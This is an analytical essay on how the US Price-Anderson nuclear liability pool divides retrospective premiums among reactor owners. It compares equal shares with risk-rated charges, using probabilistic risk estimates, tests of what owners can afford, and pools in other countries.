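A reactor owner may be unable to pay its premium even if it knows the amount. In U.S. Senate testimony in 2002, a witness questioned the premises of retrospective funding because a few companies were buying up many of the country's reactors. An equal charge per reactor is easy to calculate, but a company that owns many reactors would owe a large sum all at once.

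### The same license, the same charge

The NRC may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety, so every reactor in the pool has met that standard. If the NRC then charged one of them double because it was more dangerous, neighbors could reasonably ask why it was allowed to operate, and opponents could cite the charge in court. The NRC would have to explain why the plant was still safe enough to run.

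This argument fits the way licensing works, because a license is a yes-or-no decision and an equal charge likewise makes no distinctions among license holders. The congressional committees that explained the 1975 and 2005 amendments did not offer this argument.

However, a minimum standard doesn't make everyone who meets it equally safe. Licensed drivers pay different insurance premiums, and those who pay more are still allowed to drive. Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that some plants were better operated than others, and INPO's grades depend on that being true. The NRC also publishes assessments of how individual plants perform.

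Some differences in risk have nothing to do with compliance. The same accident would cost more near a large city than in open country, so charging a plant near a city more would not suggest that its owner had broken a rule. Congress accepted this in 1975 when it allowed discounts based on size and location. The legal argument is a better reason to keep the NRC from setting risk ratings than to have no ratings at all, since an insurer could price the remaining risk without reopening the license.

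### Sparing weak plants

A plant with poor equipment or training may need to spend heavily to improve. If a bad rating also raised the owner's premium, the owner might have less money for those improvements. Equal shares avoid this problem and let strong and weak operators belong to the pool on the same terms.

INPO's founders took a similar view of weak plants. Wilkinson said that some utilities were ahead in investment and training and that others would need more help, which INPO would provide. Reliabilityweb describes an example of such help at Entergy's River Bend plant in Louisiana, which had to cut power and shut down in 2006 because of problems that could affect its fuel. A reactor engineering manager from Exelon, a competitor, spent a week there advising the staff, who put his suggestions into practice over the next year.

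Lee also warned the NRC that too many demands could make plants less safe. One plan considered after Three Mile Island would have taken an estimated 13,000 person-years of work, and he feared that some utilities would be unable to give safety their full attention. He was speaking about regulation, not premiums, and he acknowledged that he had no hard data.

The worry applies less to a retrospective premium than to an ordinary one. Owners pay nothing toward losses until an accident happens, so a higher rating would take little repair money from a weak plant in a normal year, though it might make the owner's guarantee more expensive or lead lenders to see a larger potential debt. The main burden would come after an accident, when the NRC might also be ordering changes at every plant.

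Annual limits could ease that burden. In the example where the riskiest reactors pay double, the owner of each owes $43.9 million after a $3 billion accident. Under the present annual cap, the owner would pay $24.7 million in the first year, the same as it would pay that year under equal shares, and $19.2 million in the second. Congress could also extend the existing hardship deferrals to owners of a single reactor.

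An equal charge saves the owner of a weak plant money without requiring repairs. The owner can spend the savings on new equipment, pay them to shareholders or use them to keep an unprofitable plant open. The other members of the pool could help more reliably by lending staff or money for specific improvements. INPO already lends staff for this purpose.

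## The case against equal shares

The economic objection to equal shares is that an owner who makes a reactor safer pays for the work alone but shares the resulting savings with the whole pool. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act more often attack the cap on the industry's total liability, which is a separate problem that needs its own remedy. Defenders can answer both complaints by pointing out that an accident also ruins the owner's own plant.

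### What an owner gains by reducing risk

Suppose reactor i has a chance pᵢ each year of an accident bad enough to use up the whole secondary layer. The pool contains n reactors, and each owes at most D dollars per accident. Because the shares are equal, each reactor can expect to pay the same amount in an average year:

**expected yearly payment per reactor = D × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)**

A reactor's own chance of an accident is only one of the n terms in that sum. If the owner lowers it by d, the owner's expected payment falls by D × d, while the whole pool saves n × D × d. The owner of a single reactor therefore keeps 1/n of the savings, or about 1 percent with 95 reactors.

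Let n be 95 and D be $158 million, as they are today. Suppose, for illustration, that 94 of the reactors each have a one in a million chance per year of an accident that exhausts the pool, and that the remaining reactor has a ten in a million chance. The chances add up to 104 in a million, so the expected payment for every reactor, including the most dangerous one, is about $16,400 a year.

The dangerous reactor adds about $150,000 a year to the pool's expected losses (a ten-in-a-million chance of a $15 billion loss), while each of the others adds about $15,000. With equal shares, each safer reactor pays about $1,400 a year more than it adds to expected losses. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, because safer members of the pool pay part of the cost of riskier ones.

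Suppose repairs would make the dangerous reactor as safe as the rest. The pool would save about $135,000 a year, but an owner with no other reactors would save only $1,400. If the reactor had 20 years left to run and money earned 3 percent after inflation, the repairs would be worth about $2 million to the pool and $21,000 to the owner. An owner who looked only at the retrospective premium would turn down almost any serious repair.

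With a risk-rated share, the same owner would expect to pay $150,000 a year before the repairs and $15,000 afterward, and so would keep the whole saving. But even a perfectly risk-rated charge of $150,000 would be small for a nuclear plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $315 million at an assumed price of 4 cents each, so the charge would be about 0.05 percent of revenue. It would also be about a seventh of the $1.1 million that the average single-reactor site paid for its primary insurance in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

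At these odds, equal shares remove nearly all of an incentive that was already small. If accidents are more likely, every figure grows in proportion, as the table shows for a dangerous reactor that is always ten times as risky as the others.

| Yearly chance at an ordinary reactor | Expected payment by every reactor | Loss the dangerous reactor adds | Cross-subsidy from each other reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
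| 1 in a million | $16,400 | $150,000 | $1,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $164,000 | $1.5 million | $14,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 million | $15 million | $142,000 |

In the last row, the dangerous reactor's risk-rated charge would take almost 5 percent of its revenue, enough to affect decisions about repairs or even whether to keep the plant open. That row implies an accident of this size somewhere in the country about once a century, a rate the industry's record cannot rule out.

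Insurance prices are not enough to show which row is closest to the truth. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) worked backward from the average reactor's private liability premium, then $800,000 a year. If 60 percent of the premium covered administration and a serious accident would cost insurers about $35 million, insurers were charging as though each reactor had a 0.9 percent chance of a serious accident every year. That was 30 times the NRC's estimate of the chance of a core melt. At that rate, 100 reactors would have nearly one serious accident a year. Accidents were plainly not that frequent, so overheads and caution probably explain much of the gap.

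The owner of many reactors has a stronger incentive because it pays a larger share of every bill. An owner of 20 reactors bears 20/95, or about 21 percent, of any pooled loss. If it owned the dangerous reactor in the example, it would gain about $28,000 a year from the repairs instead of $1,400. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, therefore goes too far in claiming that pooling gives operators no incentive to weigh hazards particular to their own plants. The incentive is very weak for an owner of one reactor and moderate for owners of the largest fleets.

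Insurers call this problem moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when others bear part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the usual remedies, including leaving customers to bear some of their own losses, pricing each customer's risk, monitoring customers and refusing to cover the worst. The pool does not price risk, and it cannot turn away a licensed reactor because the law requires the owner to belong.

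### Testing a discount for safer reactors

Dubin and Rothwell tried to estimate how much difference a risk-based charge would make. They studied the safety equipment that the NRC required after Three Mile Island, such as computer displays that show operators the state of the reactor. The NRC set no common deadline, so owners had some choice about when to install the equipment. Waiting saved money because the equipment was getting cheaper, but it left the plant at greater risk in the meantime.

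Dubin and Rothwell modeled an owner choosing the most profitable date to install the equipment. They assumed the equipment would cost $17 million at first, with half of that cost falling by 10 percent a year, and would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 percent to 0.027 percent. They varied the maximum retrospective premium and the discount an owner would receive for installing the equipment. The table gives some of their results, in years of delay after the requirement took effect.

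| Maximum charge per reactor | No discount | 10% discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

In this model, a discount for owners who installed sped up installation far more than a higher charge for all owners did. Raising the charge from $5 million to $105 million without a discount brought installation forward by less than five months. With the charge at $65 million, a 30 percent discount brought it forward by almost two years.

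The 1/n formula explains why. With 100 reactors and a 0.03 percent chance of an accident at each, the pool would face a 3 percent chance of an accident every year. At a maximum charge of $65 million, each owner would expect to pay $1.95 million a year, and a 10 percent discount would save $195,000 of that. Without the discount, the equipment would save the owner only $1,950 a year in expected premiums, because it would prevent only one in 1,000 of the accidents the owner has to pay for.

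However, the 30 percent discount exaggerates the effect of fair pricing. The equipment reduces a reactor's risk by a tenth, so a fair discount would be 10 percent. At $65 million, that speeds up installation by about eight months rather than two years. The model also assumes that every serious accident would trigger the full charge and that owners could not pass the charge on to their customers. The first assumption overstates the premium's importance. The accident at Three Mile Island partly melted a reactor core but cost the pool nothing. The NRC could also have sped up installation by setting a deadline.

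The model is still the most direct evidence on the question because it changes how the charge responds to safety while keeping the size of the charge fixed. It is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how large the effect is.

### Obstacles to charging by risk

A fully risk-rated pool might charge the owner of a dangerous reactor more than it could pay. In the example with 95 reactors, the dangerous one accounts for 10/104 of the total risk, so its owner would owe about $1.4 billion after an accident that exhausted the pool. The owner would need 59 years to pay this at the present annual limit of $24.7 million. An owner who cannot pay the full damages is "judgment-proof", and the threat of further charges has little effect on a company that would already be bankrupt.

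Dubin and Rothwell themselves propose a milder change, which is to divide the pool's bill in the same proportions as the premiums that owners already pay for private insurance. At the time, a reactor's safety performance could lower that premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. If the same range applied to today's $158 million, an excellent reactor would owe about $126 million and a poor one about $205 million. A reactor ten times as risky as another would then owe less than twice as much, but owners would probably be able to pay, and good performance would lower their charges.

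Another objection is that nobody knows the chances of an accident well enough to price them. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, draw on the economist Göran Skogh's argument that sharing losses afterward can work better than ordinary insurance when the chances are unknown, because members do not have to agree on a premium in advance. They consider this an advantage of the American pool, along with the owners' incentive to monitor one another.

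Skogh's argument supports collecting the money after an accident, but it does not require equal shares. To divide the bill by risk, the pool needs to know only the reactors' relative risks. If one reactor is twice as dangerous as another, it should owe twice as much, whether the chances of an accident are one and two in a million or one and two in a thousand. Engineers may be able to rank plants more confidently than they can predict the next disaster, although owners could dispute the ranking.

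Congress has accepted risk-based charges in a related program. In 2007 it passed a law under which American nuclear suppliers must cover the country's contribution to an international fund for accidents abroad. Like reactor owners, the suppliers owe nothing until an accident requires a payment. But Faure and Vanden Borre explain that the law calls for a "risk-informed assessment formula" that takes account of what each company supplies, how much of it and how hazardous it is. The law weakens any claim that retrospective premiums have to be equal, though it does not prove that such a formula would work well in practice.

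Even if every owner is careful, equal shares may be unfair because some reactor designs are safer than others. Murray (2019), of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a 2010 study for the American Nuclear Society, which concluded that owners of advanced small modular reactors should not have to pay retrospective premiums for accidents at large plants. If the new designs are as safe as their developers expect, a risk-rated pool would charge these owners very little. A complete exemption would relieve them of even that small share.

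### The cap is a separate complaint

Critics often attack the $16.3 billion cap on the industry's liability together with the equal division of the pool's bill. Faure and Vanden Borre are more careful to separate the two issues, asking whether the industry faces the full cost of an accident and whether each contributor pays according to its risk. On the second question, they find that charging by the number of reactors reflects risk to a limited degree, since a company with more reactors has more chances of an accident, but does not account for technology and safety programs.

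The two rules weaken an owner's incentives in different ways. The table shows how much an owner would save in payments to the pool by making an accident at one reactor less likely, as a share of the resulting drop in the public's expected loss. It assumes that risk-rated charges match each reactor's risk exactly and that owners can pay whatever they owe.

| Rule | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
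|---|---|---|
| Equal shares with the present cap | 1% | 0.2% |
| Equal shares with no cap | 1% | 1% |
| Risk-rated shares with the present cap | 95% | 16% |
| Risk-rated shares with no cap | 95% | 99.5% |

For a $10 billion accident, the cap makes no difference because the two layers can pay the whole bill. For a $100 billion accident, abolishing the cap would make the owner's incentive to prevent it about six times as strong, but the owner would still bear only 1 percent of the loss. Risk-rated shares would do far more for safety, even under the present cap. Victims, by contrast, would gain a great deal from a higher cap but would receive the same amount however the owners divided the bill, as long as the owners paid in full.

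In the 1980s, Senators Alan Simpson and James McClure introduced a bill that would have kept the NRC's power, dating from 1975, to charge less hazardous reactors less. The bill also set a much lower limit on total compensation than the $6.5 billion that several committees preferred. Dubin and Rothwell, two economists who studied the act, regretted that the dispute over the limit also defeated the provision on unequal charges. They describe the existing law as having no such provision. They overlooked the NRC's power, which suggests that the agency had made little use of it.

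Two House bills from the same Congress would have dealt with fault after an accident by letting reactor owners sue the operator of the damaged reactor, presumably to recover what they had paid. Owners would still have shared the cost at first, but a careless company could have been made to repay them if it still had money.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

Most published estimates of a "Price-Anderson subsidy" measure what owners save by not having to insure against losses above the legal liability cap. They do not capture cross-subsidies between owners, which shift costs from one owner to another without changing the industry's total.

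The best-known estimate of the subsidy comes from Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They fitted a curve relating the size of an accident to its likelihood, using the premiums that owners paid for the first $160 million of coverage and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. From the curve they inferred what coverage above the cap would have cost. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion.

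In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that it had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting the later figure gives roughly $2 million to $6 million per reactor per year.

Anthony Heyes then questioned both results. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he pointed out that the method assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster and has priced the policy to match. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote. He thought the true subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and he put his own corrected estimate at 2 to 3 cents. Those last figures look like a slip, because even $6 million a year, spread over 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours, comes to less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

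The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) defines the subsidy as the difference between the premiums for full coverage and for the roughly $10 billion then required. Using data from NRC and Energy Department studies, it concludes that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

French estimates support the same conclusion. *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (Faure and Fiore, 2009) estimates that France's cap on operator liability, then €91 million, subsidized each reactor by between €140,000 and €3.3 million per year. The paper assumes that a major accident would cost between €10 billion and €100 billion, that a reactor core would melt once in every 10,000 to 1 million years of operation, and that 19 percent of meltdowns would become major accidents. Full coverage would add at most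 about €0.0005 to a production cost of €0.03 per kilowatt-hour.

Even the highest estimate of the French subsidy is a small fraction of the $22 million that Dubin and Rothwell calculated for an American reactor, although France's far lower liability cap should have made its subsidy larger. The estimates evidently depend more on assumptions about how often disasters happen than on the cap.

Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, argues that the cap is even lower than it looks because owners pay over several years, which reduces the real value of what they owe. The maximum charge of $158 million is worth about $139 million if the first payment comes right after the accident and the interest rate is 5 percent. The group also calculates that the lowest official estimate of the Fukushima cleanup cost is more than 15 times the size of the American pool.

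The act's supporters reply that without it a company's liability would still end at bankruptcy. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, makes this point and quotes Geoffrey Rothwell's later conclusion that the act had provided no direct subsidy. The reply has some merit, because a company with $2 billion in assets cannot pay a $50 billion judgment under any law. It is a reason to have a pool, but has little bearing on whether its members should pay equal amounts.

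Nobody has measured how much the cap itself reduces safety. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in a Canadian case about a similar cap, was confident that it made accidents more likely but said he could not tell whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent. Heyes also found "little or no" hard evidence on the question.

### The owner's own losses

An accident that costs the public billions of dollars also destroys the reactor. Its owner loses the plant's income, must buy electricity elsewhere and has to clean up the site. For most owners, these losses would be many times the retrospective premium, and they fall mainly on the company that had the accident.

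After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, arranged a $412 million line of credit to buy replacement power. State regulators took nearly a year to let it raise its rates to cover the cost, and they did not let it recover the interest, according to Dubin and Rothwell. The regulators also stopped it from earning a return on its investment in the plant, including the undamaged reactor until that reactor restarted in October 1985.

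From that experience Dubin and Rothwell estimated that an accident would cost an owner about $100 million a year, after customers paid 80 percent of a $510 million bill for replacement power. (Their output and price figures multiply to only about $365 million, which would leave the owner with $73 million.) Both amounts far exceeded the $5 million maximum charge then in force. In related work they found that owners whose plants had more equipment failures and operating errors installed the new safety displays sooner. Those owners faced the same small premium as everyone else, so something other than the premium must have prompted them, perhaps fear for their own plants or pressure from the NRC.

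Suppose an accident today would cost the owner of one reactor $5 billion that it could not recover, though the true figure would vary with the plant's age and value. If the public's losses were $1 billion, the owner would bear about 83 percent of the combined cost. That would fall to 25 percent if the public's losses were $15.5 billion, and to 5 percent if they were $100 billion. Heyes likewise says that the operator's penalty would be enormous but far less than the damage from a worst-case accident.

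Those percentages understate an owner's incentive to prevent meltdowns, since most meltdowns would harm the owner far more than the public. If 19 percent of meltdowns become major accidents, as the French estimates assume, owners would lose about five plants for every major accident that affected the public. With all of those losses included, the owner in the $15.5 billion case would bear over 60 percent of the cost that better prevention could avoid.

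Insurance and rate regulation reduce this incentive. Owners insure their property, and in 2008 the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, covered lost output at up to $4.5 million a week. State regulators may also let a utility recover part of its losses from customers. A company that owns a single plant can lose no more than its assets, unless its parent company has guaranteed its debts.

The owner's own losses also give it little reason to take precautions that protect only the public. A melted reactor is worthless to its owner whether the radiation stays inside the containment building or drifts over a city. A stronger containment building, a better evacuation plan or a more remote site may protect thousands of people without saving much of the plant. The owner would still have to consider lawsuits, its reputation and the NRC's response, but it would pay only about 1 percent of the extra damage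 through the pool. The objection to equal shares therefore still mostly applies to these precautions.

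## How much reactors and their owners differ

In a sample of eight American reactors, the estimated chance of the worst accident varies elevenfold, and its estimated cost to the public varies ninefold. The estimates are too uncertain to set an exact price for each reactor, and the differences amount to little money because such accidents are very unlikely. Owners also differ in what they can afford, mostly according to how many reactors they own.

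### How engineers estimate the risk

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each event, they trace what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and they use equipment records and estimates of human error to judge how likely each failure is.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 30 years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and workers then fail to restore power in time in one out of ten of those cases. Multiplying these figures gives core damage from this chain of failures about three times in a million years. Adding the frequencies of all the chains that would damage the core gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's fuel would suffer serious damage.

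A damaged core does not always lead to a public disaster. At Three Mile Island the core partly melted but very little radiation escaped. Later stages of an assessment estimate how often radiation would get out of the containment building and how much harm it would do.

In 1997 the NRC reviewed operators' risk assessments of their own plants. Most of the estimated core damage frequencies fell between about one in a million and one in 10,000 per year, a hundredfold range. The spread came partly from real differences between plants and partly from the analysts' assumptions.

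The draft report to Congress that Hanson approved gives a more recent figure, a 5 percent chance of core damage over ten years. This must be the chance for all the reactors combined, since a 5 percent chance at each one would mean a damaged core somewhere in the country about every two years. Spread over 94 reactors, it comes to about one in 19,000 per reactor per year.

At that rate the whole fleet would have about one such accident every 200 years, so experience can't show whether a particular plant's estimate is right. Assessments also differ in what they cover. A plant whose owner includes earthquakes and floods will look more dangerous than one whose owner leaves them out, so basing charges on these figures would give owners a reason to omit hazards.

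### What the worst accident would cost

The cost of an accident depends partly on the reactor's power, type and location. It also depends on how well the emergency response works and on the pressure inside the containment building when the reactor vessel breaks. Arceneaux and colleagues gathered worst-case estimates for eight reactors from license renewal applications.

The table gives the chance and cost of each accident from the draft that Hanson approved. The last two columns show the chance multiplied by the total cost to the public, and then by the part of that cost that the secondary layer would pay under today's limits, before any surcharge. The costs are in 2019 dollars.

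| Reactor | Setting | Chance per million years | Cost to the public | Average public cost per year | Average cost to the pool per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2, New York | Urban | 0.65 | $42.2 billion | $27,000 | $10,000 |
| Indian Point 3, New York | Urban | 0.94 | $36.8 billion | $35,000 | $14,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | Rural | 3.1 | $6.1 billion | $19,000 | $17,000 |
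| Waterford 3, Louisiana | Urban | 1.9 | $29.7 billion | $56,000 | $28,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 2, New York | Rural | 6.8 | $10.9 billion | $74,000 | $71,000 |
| Sequoyah 1, Tennessee | Rural | 6.4 | $12.0 billion | $77,000 | $74,000 |
| Sequoyah 2, Tennessee | Rural | 7.4 | $12.0 billion | $89,000 | $85,000 |
| Fermi 2, Michigan | Urban | 7.2 | $56.8 billion | $409,000 | $108,000 |

The two reactors at Nine Mile Point have the same neighbors, which makes it easier to see the effect of a reactor's power. Unit 2 produces 1.9 times as much heat as Unit 1, and its worst accident would cost 1.8 times as much. The estimated chance of that accident is also more than twice as high, so Unit 2's average public cost is four times Unit 1's.

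A reactor's location can affect the cost of an accident more than its power does. Waterford 3 produces only 7 percent more heat than Nine Mile Point 2, but its worst accident would cost almost three times as much. All four reactors in urban settings have higher estimated costs than any of the rural ones.

Containment design is harder to price. Of the 31 boiling-water reactors operating when Arceneaux and colleagues wrote, 19 had the same Mark I containment as the damaged reactors at Fukushima. In 2013 the NRC ordered owners of Mark I reactors, and of the related Mark II design, to install or improve vents that can relieve pressure during a severe accident. Fermi 2 and Nine Mile Point 1 both have Mark I containments but are at opposite ends of the table's cost range, so a surcharge based on the design alone would be the same for two very different hazards.

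A charge based only on nearby population would also fail to reflect each reactor's expected cost to the pool. The two Indian Point reactors, now closed, are about 35 miles from Manhattan and have the second- and third-highest accident costs in the table. But they have the lowest expected cost to the pool because their owner estimated such a low chance of an accident. The pool's limit also removes much of the effect of differences in damage, because the pool pays the same amount whether the public loses $20 billion or $57 billion.

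The eight reactors' expected cost to the pool averages about $51,000 per reactor per year. If the whole pool resembled this sample, every owner would expect to pay that much under equal shares, or between $10,000 and $108,000 under risk-rated shares. Judging by these figures, accident chances of around one in a million seem more realistic for the earlier cross-subsidy example than chances of one in 10,000.

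But the table leaves out less severe accidents, which are more likely and could also exceed the primary layer. It covers only a few plants, and the applications date from about 2004 to 2016, so some predate the safety equipment the NRC required after Fukushima. The individual estimates may also be badly wrong. If the chance of an accident at Indian Point 2 were ten times the owner's figure, that reactor's cost to the pool would rise from the lowest to the second highest.

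The damage estimates could also be too low. Arceneaux and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at more than $200 billion, over three times the highest figure in the table. That total includes replacement electricity and harm to Japan's reputation, much of which the American pool would not cover. They did not expect an American accident to do as much economic damage, but they acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain.

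### What owners can afford

The NRC has updated the 1976 affordability test by Ronald Melicher (spelled "Melcher" in some records) several times, most recently in 2020. For the 2020 update, Arceneaux and colleagues tested charges of $5 million to $150 million per reactor against the 2018 accounts of eight owners.

Their clearest measure was interest coverage, which is net income plus interest expense, divided by interest expense. They treated 2.0 as the lowest acceptable ratio for a company with steady revenue. They also compared earnings per share and return on shareholders' equity with industry averages of $2.68 and 9.27 percent, and checked whether each company would have enough cash. A drop of more than 10 to 15 percent in these measures suggested financial strain.

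The interest coverage figures below come from the draft that Hanson approved. The other columns apply today's annual limit of $24.7 million per reactor to the same accounts. Some figures are fractions because some companies own parts of reactors.

| Owner | Reactors owned | Most it could owe in a year | Share of 2018 pre-tax earnings | Interest coverage at $20 million per reactor | Interest coverage at $50 million per reactor |
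|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exelon | 17.35 | $429 million | 19% | 2.15 | 1.83 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 7 | $173 million | 15% | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| Duke Energy | 9.38 | $232 million | 8% | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| FirstEnergy | 4 | $99 million | 7% | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| Xcel | 3 | $74 million | 5% | 2.73 | 2.61 |
| Public Service Enterprise Group | 3.10 | $77 million | 4% | 3.92 | 3.77 |
| Evergy | 0.90 | $22 million | 4% | 2.88 | 2.79 |
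| Pacific Gas and Electric | 2 | $49 million | made a loss | −6.38 | −6.42 |

Exelon had by far the largest revenue of the eight owners, but the charge would have strained it more than any other profitable owner because it had 17 reactors. Evergy, which had the smallest revenue and owned part of one reactor, would have had little trouble paying.

Pacific Gas and Electric failed the profit test for reasons that had little to do with nuclear power. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of claims from California wildfires. But it still had the money to pay its premiums, since its cash flow in 2018 was about $4.7 billion and it could owe at most $49 million a year for its two reactors.

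Arceneaux and colleagues' conclusion that seven of the eight owners could afford somewhere between $20 million and $50 million a year is not firm. Elsewhere in the draft, they write that six of the eight would face financial stress at charges up to $50 million, but also that every owner except FirstEnergy had enough cash to pay $50 million.

FirstEnergy's apparent failure looks like a calculation error. A charge of $5 million per reactor would cost it $20 million before tax, but in the draft its net cash flow falls by $340 million, from $325 million to minus $15 million. Nearly all of the drop comes from the draft's switch to a lower net income figure when it applies the charge. Without that switch, FirstEnergy would still have had about $190 million left after paying $50 million per reactor.

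Earnings per share is a weak test too, because a company can raise it by buying back its own shares, as Arceneaux and colleagues admit. Five of the eight owners they studied were already below the industry average before paying any retrospective premium. The accounts are also out of date, because in 2022 Exelon moved its reactors into a separate company, Constellation Energy, which doesn't have Exelon's regulated utilities to support it.

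The test therefore gives more reason to worry about large fleets than about small companies. Charging by capacity would do little to help those fleets, since an owner with many reactors usually has a lot of capacity too.

### Where the law already makes distinctions

The owner of a 100-megawatt reactor owes the pool as much as the owner of a 1,400-megawatt one, but the owner of a reactor just below the pool's 100-megawatt threshold owes it nothing. That owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance if the reactor produces more than 10 megawatts of heat, and the federal government covers up to $500 million more.

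The NRC sets the amount of insurance for these smaller reactors according to their thermal power and the population nearby. It gives people less weight the farther away they live, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the distance, so 10,000 people 5 miles from the reactor count as much as 160,000 people 20 miles away. The NRC already has a formula that combines size and location, but uses it only for reactors outside the pool.

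Congress made another exception in 2005 for plants made up of several small reactors, often called modules. If two or more reactors on one site each generate between 100 and 300 megawatts, and together no more than 1,300, they count as one reactor. The owner of four 300-megawatt modules therefore owes up to $158 million. Without the rule, the owner would owe up to $632 million, four times as much as for a single large reactor with the same output.

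Congress did not provide for modules below 100 megawatts, so a plant made up of them would owe the pool nothing, however many it had. Fifteen 80-megawatt modules could generate as much electricity as the plant with four larger ones. The NRC's staff had noted this gap by 2011. In the draft that Hanson approved, they warned that it could become a problem if one event damaged several modules and caused much more harm than an accident at a single unit. They recommended waiting for more experience before changing the law. In *Response Sheet*, Baran (2021), one of the NRC's commissioners, welcomed the staff's attention to the question.

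The question became more practical in May 2025, when the NRC approved NuScale's 77-megawatt module. If modules of this size replaced ten large reactors, the pool could lose $1.6 billion with no drop in the country's nuclear capacity. The NRC had expected to revisit the act before long. In 2021 it advised Congress to renew the act for only 10 years, mainly because advanced reactors were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it to 2065 instead.

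Some new designs might deserve a lower charge. The developers of some very small reactors expect almost no public exposure to radiation from any accident they have considered. But when the NRC's staff raised the subject at public meetings, including one in December 2020, designers and industry groups said that lower risks did not require immediate changes to the insurance rules. They had less reason than owners of large reactors to ask for a discount, because many of the new designs would fall outside the pool.

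#### Reactors that have shut down

Closing a reactor does not automatically end its owner's obligation to the pool. The NRC's staff concluded in 1993 that the agency could let owners of closed reactors withdraw, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1994). They also found that hazards could remain, depending on the plant's condition and how long it had been closed. Used fuel stays radioactive long after a reactor stops running.

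Once an owner has removed the fuel from its reactor and received an exemption, it can reduce its primary insurance to $100 million and leave the pool. Federal indemnity of up to $460 million then covers the plant. This arrangement accounts for hazard only in an all-or-nothing way, because an owner pays a full share until it leaves.

The NRC's fact sheet lists one closed reactor, San Onofre Unit 1, as still in the pool, but does not explain why. Unit 1 shut down in 1992, and the NRC wrote in an exemption notice for the plant's other two reactors that it had allowed the owner, Southern California Edison, to withdraw Unit 1 from the pool in 1994. The other two reactors later left, reducing the pool from 101 members to 99, according to a letter from the insurers in the NRC's files, but that total does not show whether Unit 1 was still a member.

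The owner may never have used its permission to withdraw Unit 1, or the fact sheet may be wrong. If the fact sheet is wrong, the pool has 94 members and can raise about $158 million less than the NRC's count implies. There is no published explanation for keeping a reactor that closed more than 30 years ago in the pool at the full charge.

### Pools that divide the cost differently

Germany's nuclear companies agreed to share accident costs unequally. From 2002, German law required each operator to have €2.5 billion available for an accident. Insurance supplied about €256 million, and the operators' parent companies signed a solidarity agreement in 2001 to cover the other €2.24 billion. E.ON, the largest, took on 42 percent, about its share of the country's nuclear capacity in 2010.

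The German agreement did not rate plants for safety, but it required the operator responsible for an accident to use its own money first, and then its parent company's, before the other companies contributed anything. A solvent German company could therefore have had to pay all of the uninsured loss itself, while an American owner of one reactor pays about 1 percent of the pool's bill.

Japan had no such pool when the Fukushima accident happened, so its government created one afterward. The draft that Hanson approved describes a state-backed institution that pays compensation with help from government bonds and contributions from companies with nuclear plants. The bonds initially came to ¥5 trillion (about $60 billion at the time). Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the damaged reactors, had to agree to pay compensation without a limit in return for the help.

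The regular contributions mostly follow the size of each company's nuclear business. TEPCO's share was about 35 percent, close to its share of Japan's nuclear capacity before the accident. As the company responsible, TEPCO also owes special contributions that the others do not. The other companies began paying only after the accident, so they had no chance to object to TEPCO's safety practices beforehand as fellow members of a pool.

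The international fund for nuclear accidents, which the United States has joined, collects money from countries rather than companies. Each country's contribution depends on its nuclear capacity and its United Nations assessment, which reflects its ability to pay, but not on how safely it runs its reactors. A cap keeps the United States from owing a disproportionate amount.

| Pool | How members divide the cost | Does a member's safety record affect its share? | Extra burden on the member responsible? |
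|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Equally for each large reactor | No | No |
| Germany | By fixed percentages close to nuclear capacity | No | Yes, it pays first |
| Japan | Mostly by size of nuclear business | No | Yes, special contributions |
| International fund | By national capacity and United Nations assessment | No | No |

In 2007 Congress ordered a risk-based formula for American suppliers' payments toward this fund, but the Energy Department had still not issued a final rule by 2021. The delay suggests that such a formula is much harder to agree on than a count of reactors or megawatts, though it does not prove that risk-rated shares are unworkable.

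### What the data could justify

Dividing the premiums by reactor capacity would be the easiest alternative to defend. Capacity is public and hard to manipulate, and the comparison at Nine Mile Point suggests that it tracks the size of an accident at a given site fairly well. With the 96,557 megawatts operating in 2020, a $3 billion accident would cost owners about $25,900 per megawatt. A 550-megawatt reactor would owe $14 million and a 1,400-megawatt one $36 million, whereas under equal premiums each would owe about $26 million.

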